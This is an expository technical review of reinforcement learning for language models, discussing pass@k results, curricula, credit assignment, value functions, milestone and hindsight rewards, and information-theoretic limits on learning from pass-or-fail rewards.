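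Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The starting models for mathematics were base models, while those for programming and images had already been through some instruction training. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better when they had only a few attempts, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$.

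They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

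In a separate comparison on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which were among those 23.

A model can guess a numerical answer if it has enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 such questions it answered correctly. A model is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests by luck, and the programming results showed the same pattern.

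However, the results in the paper's tables are less one-sided than its main claim. Three of the six reinforcement-learning algorithms compared scored slightly above the base model in pass@256 on the test problems, and all six did on MATH500, another set of mathematics problems. So reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, although the range shrank steadily in the longer run shown above.

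Yue and colleagues also found that a model could learn to solve problems outside its original range by training on a stronger model's solutions. This is imitation, and it requires that the stronger model can already solve the problems.

### Lost and gained problems

The fall in pass@k probably comes mostly from problems that the base model solves only occasionally. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 92% chance of containing no success. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can settle on a wrong approach to such a problem before it ever samples the correct one. (RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", is a common name for this kind of training.)

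A model can learn to solve new problems even as its average score falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, it failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, it solved 70 of them at least once.

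Most of these gains could be luck. If a model's chance of solving a problem is the same in two equal rounds of testing, a single success has a 50% chance of falling in the second round. With five successes, the chance that all of them fall in the second round is only about 3%. Of the 70 problems, 43 had only one correct attempt, and only three had five or more.

By the end of training, after 20 passes, the model could solve 38 of the 265 problems it could not solve before, but it had lost 152 of the 711 it could. Luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Among problems with at least five correct answers before or after training, there were three gains and 32 losses. The evidence for losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence for gains.

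These losses may be avoidable. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping earlier would have kept most of the benefit. Chen and colleagues also tried a method that concentrates on problems the model rarely or never solves and skips those it solves at least half the time. The model trained this way matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks.

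The gains were small, though, at 0.4 points or less on three benchmarks and 10 points (three of 30 problems) on the fourth, the 2025 AIME. The method prevented losses, but it didn't clearly extend what the model could do.

### When does a likelier solution count as a new ability?

Making existing skills more reliable can alone make a new task feasible. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a five-step problem. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the problem in 0.24% of attempts ($0.3^5$). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, the success rate rises to 17%, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

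One experiment used made-up algebraic systems so that the models couldn't have seen the answers before. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models were trained only on single operations, then tested on problems with two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight. The average success rate on these was about 60%. However, the Llama and Gemma models got noticeably worse at some single operations that they had been good at.

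Wang and colleagues call this a new ability because they count a problem as out of reach if the model fails it in 128 straight attempts. But their five-step example shows how much being "out of reach" depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024.

If a model fails all $k$ attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as about $3/k$ (at 95% confidence), or 2.3% for 128 attempts. A language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve everything. Pass@k therefore shows which problems a model solves within $k$ attempts, but not whether the rest are impossible for it.

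*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features inside the model that had no measurable association with reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. This suggests that training can build something new, though it doesn't show that the trained model can solve problems the base model couldn't.

The dispute matters less than it might seem for the argument about surpassing people. If a task's answers are easy to check, a developer could run the base model 1,000 times and keep the answer that passes, but nobody can run a month-long project 1,000 times. If reinforcement learning turns a one-in-a-million success into a one-in-five success, it has in practice given the model an ability, whether or not the base model could have produced the solution by chance. The base model's limits also differ from people's, since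 it may be able to combine familiar steps in ways that nobody has tried.

The more important question is whether training can reach solutions the model never samples at first. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do, but may unlock new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its ability. If so, developers need to keep supplying tasks near that edge.

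### Starting short and making tasks longer

A *curriculum* is a sequence of training tasks that get harder as the model improves. The model learns most from tasks it sometimes solves. If it succeeds 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure. That share rises to 57% at a 10% success rate and to over 99% at 50%.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, built a curriculum by joining school mathematics problems from GSM8K into chains. The answer to one problem becomes a number in the next, and the model is rewarded only for the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. They compared this with other ways of using the same amount of computing:

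| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum, one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

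Training only on chains of five made the model worse at them, probably because it had too few successes to learn from. The curriculum nearly tripled its accuracy on them. On chains of six to eight, which were longer than any it had trained on, the curriculum-trained model stayed well ahead of both the original model and a model trained on ordinary GSM8K problems, even with 128 attempts.

This result is better evidence than most of the others that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range, because the training used no stronger model and no worked solutions. Part of the improvement could come from getting used to the chain format, but the model also improved on problems that didn't use it. On the 2024 AIME, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on GSM8K. The trained model still failed nine out of ten chains of five school problems.

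Accuracy on single steps isn't always enough to solve a chain of them. The original model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it should have solved about 69% of chains of two if its errors were independent, but it solved only 35%. Motwani and colleagues think it also needed to learn to keep track of earlier results. Wang and colleagues' models gained much more from training on single steps, perhaps because they started out worse at those steps.

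Motwani and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model of such chains. In this model, the strength of the training signal is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate. If training starts on full-length chains, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length. With a curriculum, the number grows only linearly, because the model has almost mastered the earlier steps before each new one is added. The proof assumes that training on later steps doesn't make the model forget earlier ones. That may not hold in practice, given the losses that Wang and colleagues saw.

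In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) made problems harder rather than longer. In each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts a model needed to solve each training problem. They then gave it a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond its limit before applying reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

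This doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, since the worked solutions may have supplied the missing ideas. Some of the baseline scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model designed for this kind of reasoning, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt. The test setup, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have lowered its score. If so, some of the improvement could come from adapting to that setup.

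Longer training may also help. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that this works when developers control the training carefully. But the models that Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues trained lost the ability to solve more and more problems as training went on, so extra training time alone isn't enough.

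All of these curricula need a supply of tasks slightly beyond what the model can do. Such tasks are easy to generate for chains of arithmetic problems, because a program can add another link and compute the new answer. They are much harder to create for a scientific project that takes months. A developer could train a model on short experiments first, but it may not learn from them how to choose a research question or when to abandon an approach. When the model moves on to the full project, it may receive no reward until the end.

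## Working out which actions earned the reward

When a policy succeeds, the training program still has to work out which of its actions deserve the credit, which is called the *credit assignment* problem. Under GRPO, useless actions get the same credit as decisive ones. Over many attempts, the credit for useless actions averages out, because they turn up about as often in failures as in successes. Longer episodes contain more useless actions, so the averaging takes more attempts.

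### One decisive choice in a hundred

Suppose an episode has 100 choices between left and right, and the policy makes each one at random. Only the 37th choice affects the reward, which is 1 for going right and 0 for going left. The average reward is 0.5, so a successful attempt has an advantage of 0.5 and a failed one has an advantage of −0.5.

Each choice has its own parameter, and a higher value makes going right more likely. At even odds, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 if the policy went right and −0.5 if it went left. The update multiplies this gradient by the advantage, so every parameter moves up or down by 0.25.

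The update for choice 37 is always +0.25, because succeeding after going right and failing after going left both make going right more likely. Each of the other 99 parameters moves up or down by 0.25 with equal probability. These random changes have a combined size of $0.25 \times \sqrt{99} \approx 2.5$, about ten times the size of the useful one.

Averaging over $N$ attempts leaves the useful change as it was and divides the noise by $\sqrt{N}$. For an episode with $n$ choices,

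$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{n-1}}.$$

The signal therefore takes 99 attempts to match the noise when there are 100 choices, and 999 when there are 1,000. In this example the noise only makes the other parameters drift, but in a neural network all the choices share parameters, so the noise can also disturb the choice that matters.

The square root appears because the choices are independent and evenly balanced. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that no general formula gives the noise from episode length alone. If one habit determined all 99 irrelevant choices, their changes would add up to about 25 instead of 2.5. If the policy already made each of those choices the same way 99% of the time, the noise would fall to about 0.5. Many of a language model's tokens are close to certain, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens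 is less noisy than you would expect from its length.

The attempts also contain more information than this update uses. Suppose the learner knew that exactly one choice mattered and kept a record of every attempt. A wrong explanation, such as "going left at choice 12 wins", has a 50% chance of fitting each new result. After 15 attempts, there is less than a 1% chance that any wrong explanation still fits them all. With 1,000 choices, getting below 1% takes 18 attempts.

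### Are longer tasks always harder to learn?

Two theorems appear to give opposite answers. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) analysed a task with $n$ steps in which the policy gets each step right independently with a fixed probability $p$, and earns a reward only if it gets them all right. They proved that the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$.

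The theorem covers a single gradient estimate, not a whole training run. But averaging over $N$ attempts improves the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so keeping the ratio constant takes a number of attempts proportional to $1/p^n$. If $p$ is 0.8, going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies the attempts needed by about 87. This is largely the previous section's problem of reaching a first success, because nearly every attempt scores zero. The proof leaves out a baseline, but adding one would help little, since the average reward is close to zero when success is rare.

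The same analysis shows how much partial credit could help. If the policy gets a single final score for the share of steps it completed, the ratio falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ under some further conditions, as it does in the 100-choice example. If each step gets credit separately, the ratio stays roughly constant when every step depends on the one before, and grows as $\sqrt{n}$ when the steps are independent problems.

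Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, reached a much more optimistic result for *tabular* problems, which have a fixed, finite number of states and actions. They presented an algorithm for which the number of episodes needed to learn such a problem grows only logarithmically with the episode's length. This disproved other researchers' conjecture that the number must grow at least in proportion to some power of the length.

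Their algorithm lists candidate policies that are certain to include a good one. As it tries some of them, it records what followed each action in each state, and it uses those records to simulate the rest. It can therefore evaluate an enormous number of policies with relatively few real episodes, much as the learner in the 100-choice example could rule out many explanations at once.

This algorithm is impractical for real tasks. The bound in its guarantee grows with the fifth power of the number of states and the fourth power of the number of actions. For 100 states and two actions, those terms alone come to $1.6 \times 10^{11}$, although Wang and colleagues suspect that a much smaller number would be enough. The algorithm also needs an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

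Both theorems cap the total reward for an episode at 1, so that assumption doesn't explain the disagreement. One difference is that the policy gradient in Fu and colleagues' theorem uses only the final score, while the tabular algorithm also uses the state it reaches after every action. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a right option and a wrong one that leads to a recognisable dead end. A policy that chooses at random and learns only from the final score will need about a million attempts to succeed once. A learner that remembers the dead ends needs at most 21, because each failure rules out one wrong option.

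The other difference is whether states repeat. In a tabular problem, the number of states stays fixed as episodes get longer, so a long episode returns to the same states and provides more data about each. A language model's state is its whole history, which almost never repeats, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. A guarantee that depends on the number of states is therefore of little use. Wang and colleagues reported in 2020 that methods for very large state spaces still needed more episodes for longer tasks unless every action had a fully predictable result.

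Long tasks are hard to learn when the learner can't tell, partway through an attempt, how well it is going or whether it resembles an earlier one, so length alone doesn't make a task hard.

### Value functions

A value function is meant to supply that judgement. In the 100-choice example, the expected reward is 0.5 until choice 37, when it jumps to 1 or drops to 0 and stays there. If each action's credit is the change in value that follows it, choice 37 gets 0.5 or −0.5 and the other 99 get zero. With a perfect value function, one attempt would be enough to find the decisive choice.

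Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for value functions in an interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. He pointed out that a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without finishing the game. Similarly, a model might spend a thousand steps on an approach to a mathematics problem before concluding it is unpromising. A value function could then penalise the decision to take that approach, long before the model has an answer.

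Patel raised an objection from DeepSeek's paper on R1 that a partial solution may be a poor guide to the final result. A programmer can start with a wrong idea, go back and still finish with working code. Sutskever replied that this objection showed a "lack of faith in deep learning", and that he expected value functions to be useful even if they were hard to train. He offered no evidence for this. He also said that anything a value function makes possible can be done without one, "just more slowly". Slower might mean ten times as many attempts on a task with 20 steps, and more attempts than anyone could run on a task with thousands.

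### Learning from later estimates

There are two main ways to train a value function. One is to wait for the final result and train every earlier estimate to predict it. This is accurate on average, but each result is a noisy target, because it also reflects everything that happened later. The other is *temporal-difference learning*, which trains each estimate to match the next reward plus the estimate for the following state. *Q-learning*, the best-known version, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and trains it towards

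$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The learner can apply this to any recorded step, including steps from old policies or from people, so it can reuse data many times. PPO and GRPO need fresh attempts from the current policy.

However, an error in one estimate becomes part of the target for the estimate before it. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The larger estimate is 0.6 three times out of four and 0.4 the rest of the time, so it averages 0.55. Taking the maximum therefore adds 0.05 on average, even though the errors average zero. If this happens at every step, the overestimate reaches 0.5 after ten steps without discounting. Discounting limits the overestimate, but it can still approach $0.05/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5 for $\gamma = 0.99$, even if the most anyone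 can earn in the task is 1.

Park's *Q-learning is not yet scalable* argues that this accumulation of errors is the main reason Q-learning works poorly on tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. These errors would also explain why practitioners rarely set $\gamma$ above 0.999. OpenAI Five used 0.9997, but it trained with PPO, which relies less on chains of estimates. According to Park, the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, including AlphaZero and today's language models, also avoided one-step temporal-difference learning.

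In 2025 Park and his co-authors tested the claim on simulated robots that had to move blocks, solve puzzles or walk through mazes over more than 1,000 steps. They gave the learners up to a billion recorded examples, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and made sure the data covered everything needed to solve the tasks. None of the four standard methods solved every task, and they often stopped improving far below the best possible performance. Larger models and longer training didn't fix this.

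The only remedy that worked consistently was to shorten the chain of estimates. One simple way is to add up the real rewards over several steps before using an estimate. With 50 steps at a time, a 1,000-step task needs a chain of 20 estimates instead of 1,000. Methods that split the task into two levels, with one part choosing subgoals and another carrying them out, did even better.

Two of the four standard methods, an imitation method and one that learns directly from recorded outcomes, don't train estimates on later estimates, yet they failed too. The failures therefore don't prove that compounding errors were to blame. The improvement from shorter chains is stronger evidence that they were. But the techniques that shorten the chains only divide their length by a constant, as Park acknowledges, so the same problem should return on long enough tasks.

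### Can a value function judge a language agent's actions?

In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested how well PPO's value function ranks a language model's possible actions. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. From the same point in an episode, they sampled several next actions and played each one out several times to see which did best. The value function ranked actions less accurately the further they were from the end of the episode, and its rankings were close to random for the earliest third of decisions.

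This is a serious problem for Sutskever's proposal, because the final result is least informative about early decisions. Better value functions may still be possible. Playing out each option several times did produce a usable ranking, but doing that for every decision in training would multiply the number of steps the agent has to run.

Liu and colleagues' own method, SCALE, adds a second output that predicts the probability that the attempt will succeed. The method trains this output on whether each attempt actually succeeded, so errors don't pass from one estimate to the next. If an action raises the predicted probability from 40% to 55%, it gets a credit of 0.15, plus a share of any later changes. SCALE also checks the predictions during training and ignores the credit based on them if they are no better than always guessing the average success rate.

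SCALE beat the other reinforcement-learning methods in most cases across five benchmarks and three models, though the gains were modest, at up to 4.1 percentage points. The expected reward equals the probability of success when the only reward is 1 for success at the end and there is no discounting, so the gain probably comes from training the estimate differently rather than from predicting something new.

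### Rewards for intermediate steps

Developers can also score each step. This *process reward* usually comes from a person or another model that judges whether the step is logically correct. However, a model can write many correct steps without getting closer to the answer.

Fu and colleagues' alternative gives credit for progress along a known solution. Another model breaks a reference solution into intermediate results, and the policy earns a reward each time it reaches a new one. Reaching the final answer earns full credit by any route, so the policy doesn't have to copy the reference. They tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on generated arithmetic problems that need at least 8, 16 or 24 steps:

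| Reward during training | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each part | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Reference points reached, as one score | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Reference points, credited part by part | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Rewarding only the final answer was enough on short problems, where part-by-part credit did slightly worse. On longer problems, part-by-part credit did better than any other method in the table, though the model still failed four out of five of the longest ones. The process reward did worse than rewarding only the final answer at every length.

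The results on real competition mathematics were much less clear. With progress rewards, a larger Qwen3 model scored 37.9% on the 2025 HMMT, a student competition, compared with 35.4% with GRPO. On the 2025 AIME it scored 53.5%, below GRPO's 56.0%.

This method also needs a reference solution to every training problem. In the mathematics experiments, one of Google's Gemini models wrote these solutions. A policy trained this way might go on to solve harder problems, but the method can't train it on problems that no person or model has solved.

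### Milestones

In some environments, a training method can detect progress without a worked solution. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced BEACON, which treats changes such as picking up an object or heating it as milestones. It splits each attempt at these milestones and gives every action in a completed part some credit, with more for actions close to the milestone. It then compares that credit only with the credit in other attempts that reached the same milestone. An agent that heats an egg but then puts it in the wrong place still gets credit for heating it.

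They first measured how much GRPO was missing. During training in ALFWorld, between 39% and 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task. At the peak, more than 40% of actions got positive credit in some attempts and negative credit in others, even though the agent took them in the same state. Some of this is expected, since an action that makes no difference should get mixed credit that cancels out. But contradictory credit for a useful action slows learning.

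With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, BEACON succeeded on 92.9% of the long tasks, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. The gap was smaller on short tasks, where BEACON succeeded on 96.8% and GRPO on 76.7%. An earlier method called GiGPO, which compares actions taken in identical states, had already reached 79.5% on the long tasks, so about two-thirds of the improvement over GRPO did not require milestones. When trained to copy ideal solutions, the model succeeded on only 43% of all tasks, compared with 91.4% with BEACON.

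"Long" here means that the shortest solution takes more than seven steps. The long tasks may all be a single type of chore, moving two objects, because the long-task scores listed for GRPO, GiGPO and several other methods are identical to the scores Liu and colleagues list for that chore. If so, learning that one chore well would account for much of the gain.

The designer also has to identify milestones in advance. This is easy for heating an egg and fairly easy for some parts of software work, such as getting a program to compile. It is much harder in research, because people often learn only afterwards which intermediate results mattered.

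### Hindsight and the model's own summaries

After an attempt succeeds, a model can look back and judge which actions helped. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, HCAPO, on a ratio from earlier theory. The ratio is the probability of an action given the eventual success, divided by its probability beforehand. If knowing the outcome makes an action twice as likely, the action gets twice the credit.

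HCAPO estimates the numerator of this ratio by putting the successful outcome in the model's prompt and measuring the probability the model then assigns to each action. For the denominator, it uses the average of these probabilities over the whole attempt instead of calculating a separate value for each action. This can distort the credit. Suppose an attempt has two actions, a routine one with a probability of 0.9 with or without knowledge of the outcome, and a crucial one whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when the outcome is known. The true ratios are 1 and 2. Dividing by the average of 0.65 gives about 1.4 for the routine action and 0.6 for the crucial one, which reverses their order.

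HCAPO partly protects against this by never reducing an action's credit in a successful attempt. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it had a success rate of 91.4% in ALFWorld and 73.8% in WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Still, a method that gives extra credit to actions the model rates as natural could be poorly suited to discovering strategies that would surprise people.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GACA, a method that gives surprising actions closer attention. When the model's response is unusual for that attempt, GACA relies more on comparisons with other actions taken in the same situation and less on the final result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 98.2% success in ALFWorld. With a smaller model, randomly shuffling GACA's measure of surprise among the steps cut success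 from 96.9% to 88.5%, so the measure seems to help. The headline scores are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers trained one model of each size and reported its best checkpoint.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit using summaries that a search agent already needs to write. When the agent's history gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites the earlier steps that provided important evidence. Those citations determine which steps get extra credit. A model could abuse this by citing everything, so the training program compares similar searches across attempts at the same question. It increases the credit for a search cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones, and removes the bonus if the search is cited in both successful and failed attempts. Searches cited repeatedly, but only in failed attempts, get a larger penalty.

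On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, Self-Credit beat the strongest competing methods by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so the leads were about seven and five questions. Self-Credit also led by four to five points on two other sets of research questions. Comparing attempts at the same question works because they often retrieve the same documents, but two attempts at a long software project may soon have little in common.

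### How long the test tasks are

ALFWorld stops an attempt after 50 steps, and the GACA researchers allowed 15 in WebShop, but the repair agents described earlier could take 100 turns, and a game of Dota 2 has about 20,000 actions. ALFWorld is also becoming too easy to be useful for comparing the methods, several of which now succeed more than 90% of the time.

The environments suit these remedies in other ways. The household simulator reports exactly what has changed, the same states come up repeatedly, and an agent can retry a task as often as the developer likes. The models are also small, mostly between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model may waste fewer actions, leaving less for better credit assignment to fix, but it would also take on longer tasks. Fu and colleagues say their method still needs testing on larger models and on longer work such as programming.

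OpenAI Five shows that training on much longer episodes is possible. But its training used a value function and hand-designed intermediate rewards, and OpenAI could run a very large number of simulated games in parallel.

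## How much each episode teaches, and what it costs

On a long task, a language model may have to generate thousands or millions of tokens before it gets a score, and the score is often only a pass or a fail. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues that this gives the model very little to learn from per hour of computing, and that the problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

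### At most one bit

In information theory, the amount you learn from a result depends on how uncertain you were beforehand. If an attempt passes with probability $p$, finding out whether it passed gives you, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. At a success rate of 50%, this is exactly 1 bit, the most that a pass-or-fail result can provide. At 1%, it is $0.01 \times 6.64 + 0.99 \times 0.0145 \approx 0.08$ bits, because the result is nearly always the failure you expected. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula. If the attempt took a million tokens, the model gets a millionth of a bit per token in the first case and less than a tenth of that in the second.

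Text prediction gives the model something to learn at every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, but text is partly predictable, so each token provides less than that. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training. A million tokens of text therefore provide about 3 million bits, while a million-token attempt at a task provides at most one bit.

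The million tokens are Ord's guess at the length of the hardest training tasks in 2025. He based it on METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, which could use up to about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. With that allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. The ratio is less extreme on shorter problems. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and that much text would offer about 36,000 bits.

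Ord calls these upper limits. A model may not absorb everything it receives, and much of what it could learn from internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little use.

### The yield depends on the success rate

Patel points out in *bits per sample* that the information a model gets per unit of computing is the number of attempts it can make, multiplied by the information in each result. Longer attempts reduce the number it can make, and the information in each result depends on how often the model succeeds.

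He compares two ways of teaching a model a one-token answer. If a trainer shows it the right answer, it learns $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it had given that answer. If it has to guess and finds out only whether it was right, it learns $H(p)$ bits on average.

| Success rate | Shown the right answer | Told only pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
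| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

Above a 50% success rate, the pass-or-fail result is more informative. But a model that starts with a success rate of one in 100,000 has to improve tenfold four times to reach 10%, and over most of that range it learns almost nothing from each guess. Patel assumes that each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computing. This assumption is rough, since later improvements usually take more, but the model still has to get through the low success rates first.

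This is another reason self-play works so well, since each result gives nearly one bit of information when the win rate is about 50%. Pre-training and curricula also help because they move the success rate towards the middle of the table.

### What a few bits can do

AlphaGo Zero shows that a learner can become very good at something without being given much information. In its first three days of training, it played 4.9 million games and overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. The results of those games contained at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes. The tree search also produced a training target for every move, but it computed those targets from the rules and the network itself. Computing can make up for a shortage of information if the learner can work out what it needs by practising, but it can't supply facts that the learner has no way to work out, such as a customer's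 unstated preferences.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, at first agreed with Ord but later changed his mind. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he argues that most of the bits in text prediction are about wording, which is noise for the purposes of the task, while the single bit from a task records whether the model succeeded, which is what the developer wants to improve.

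Suppose a model already knows 1,000 ways to approach a type of problem, and one of them works much better than the others. Identifying that one takes about 10 bits. A page of 500 tokens contains about 1,500 bits at Ord's rate, but possibly none about which approach to use.

Millidge's main evidence is that reinforcement learning does better than repeatedly training a model on its own successful attempts, even though the second method has a target at every token. He gives no figures, and the comparison doesn't really test his explanation. The model wrote those attempts itself, so the only new information is which ones passed. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the policy-gradient formula updates the model in the same direction as training on the successes. Reinforcement learning may do better simply because it also uses the failures.

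He concedes that the counting argument is correct, and that reinforcement learning could not teach a model a language from scratch. Reinforcement learning works when the model is already close to the behaviour the developer wants. A small change to the parameters can then make a large difference to what the model does.

Millidge discussed this further with Patel, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026). A Chinese-language summary by Zhang Yaqi, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, reports Millidge's estimate that earlier training on synthetic reasoning data takes a model about 80% of the way to its final form. O'Neill said that reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters very little. This helps the model keep its general abilities but limits how much new knowledge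 the training can add.

So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ord also thinks reinforcement learning can take a system well past human ability at a narrow task. But because of the shortage of information, he expects models to improve at what developers train them on and much less elsewhere.

### Getting more than one bit

Partial scores carry more information. A count of how many of ten tests passed has 11 possible values, so it can provide up to 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory provide 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Either way, a single score at the end is far too little to close a gap of millions. Separate scores for each part of the task help more, because their number can grow with the length of the task. They can also require more compute, since a learned grader uses some of its own, as *Where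 Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out.

The attempt itself also contains a lot of information. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who has run several companies and learned very little of what she knows from whether the last one succeeded. A repair agent sees thousands of lines of error messages and test output. A policy-gradient update trains the agent's actions and not its predictions of what the computer will print, so the agent can use that output during the attempt but keeps little of it afterwards. The one-bit limit therefore comes from the training method, and a method that also learned from observations would not have it.

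### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Ord also tried to measure how much models improve with more reinforcement learning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on the AIME. One showed accuracy rising with the computing used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with the computing used to answer each question (*inference compute*).

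Ord compared the charts' slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement-learning compute. Because the reinforcement-learning line is about half as steep, the same gain takes four tenfold increases instead of two, so 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute gives the same gain as 100 times the inference compute.

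The 10,000 figure is rounded. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times the computing. Ord checked his result against a later OpenAI chart in which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. At that rate, the same gain would take about 7,400 times the computing. He also found that o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, could match o1's performance with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this supports the pattern only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which Ord assumes.

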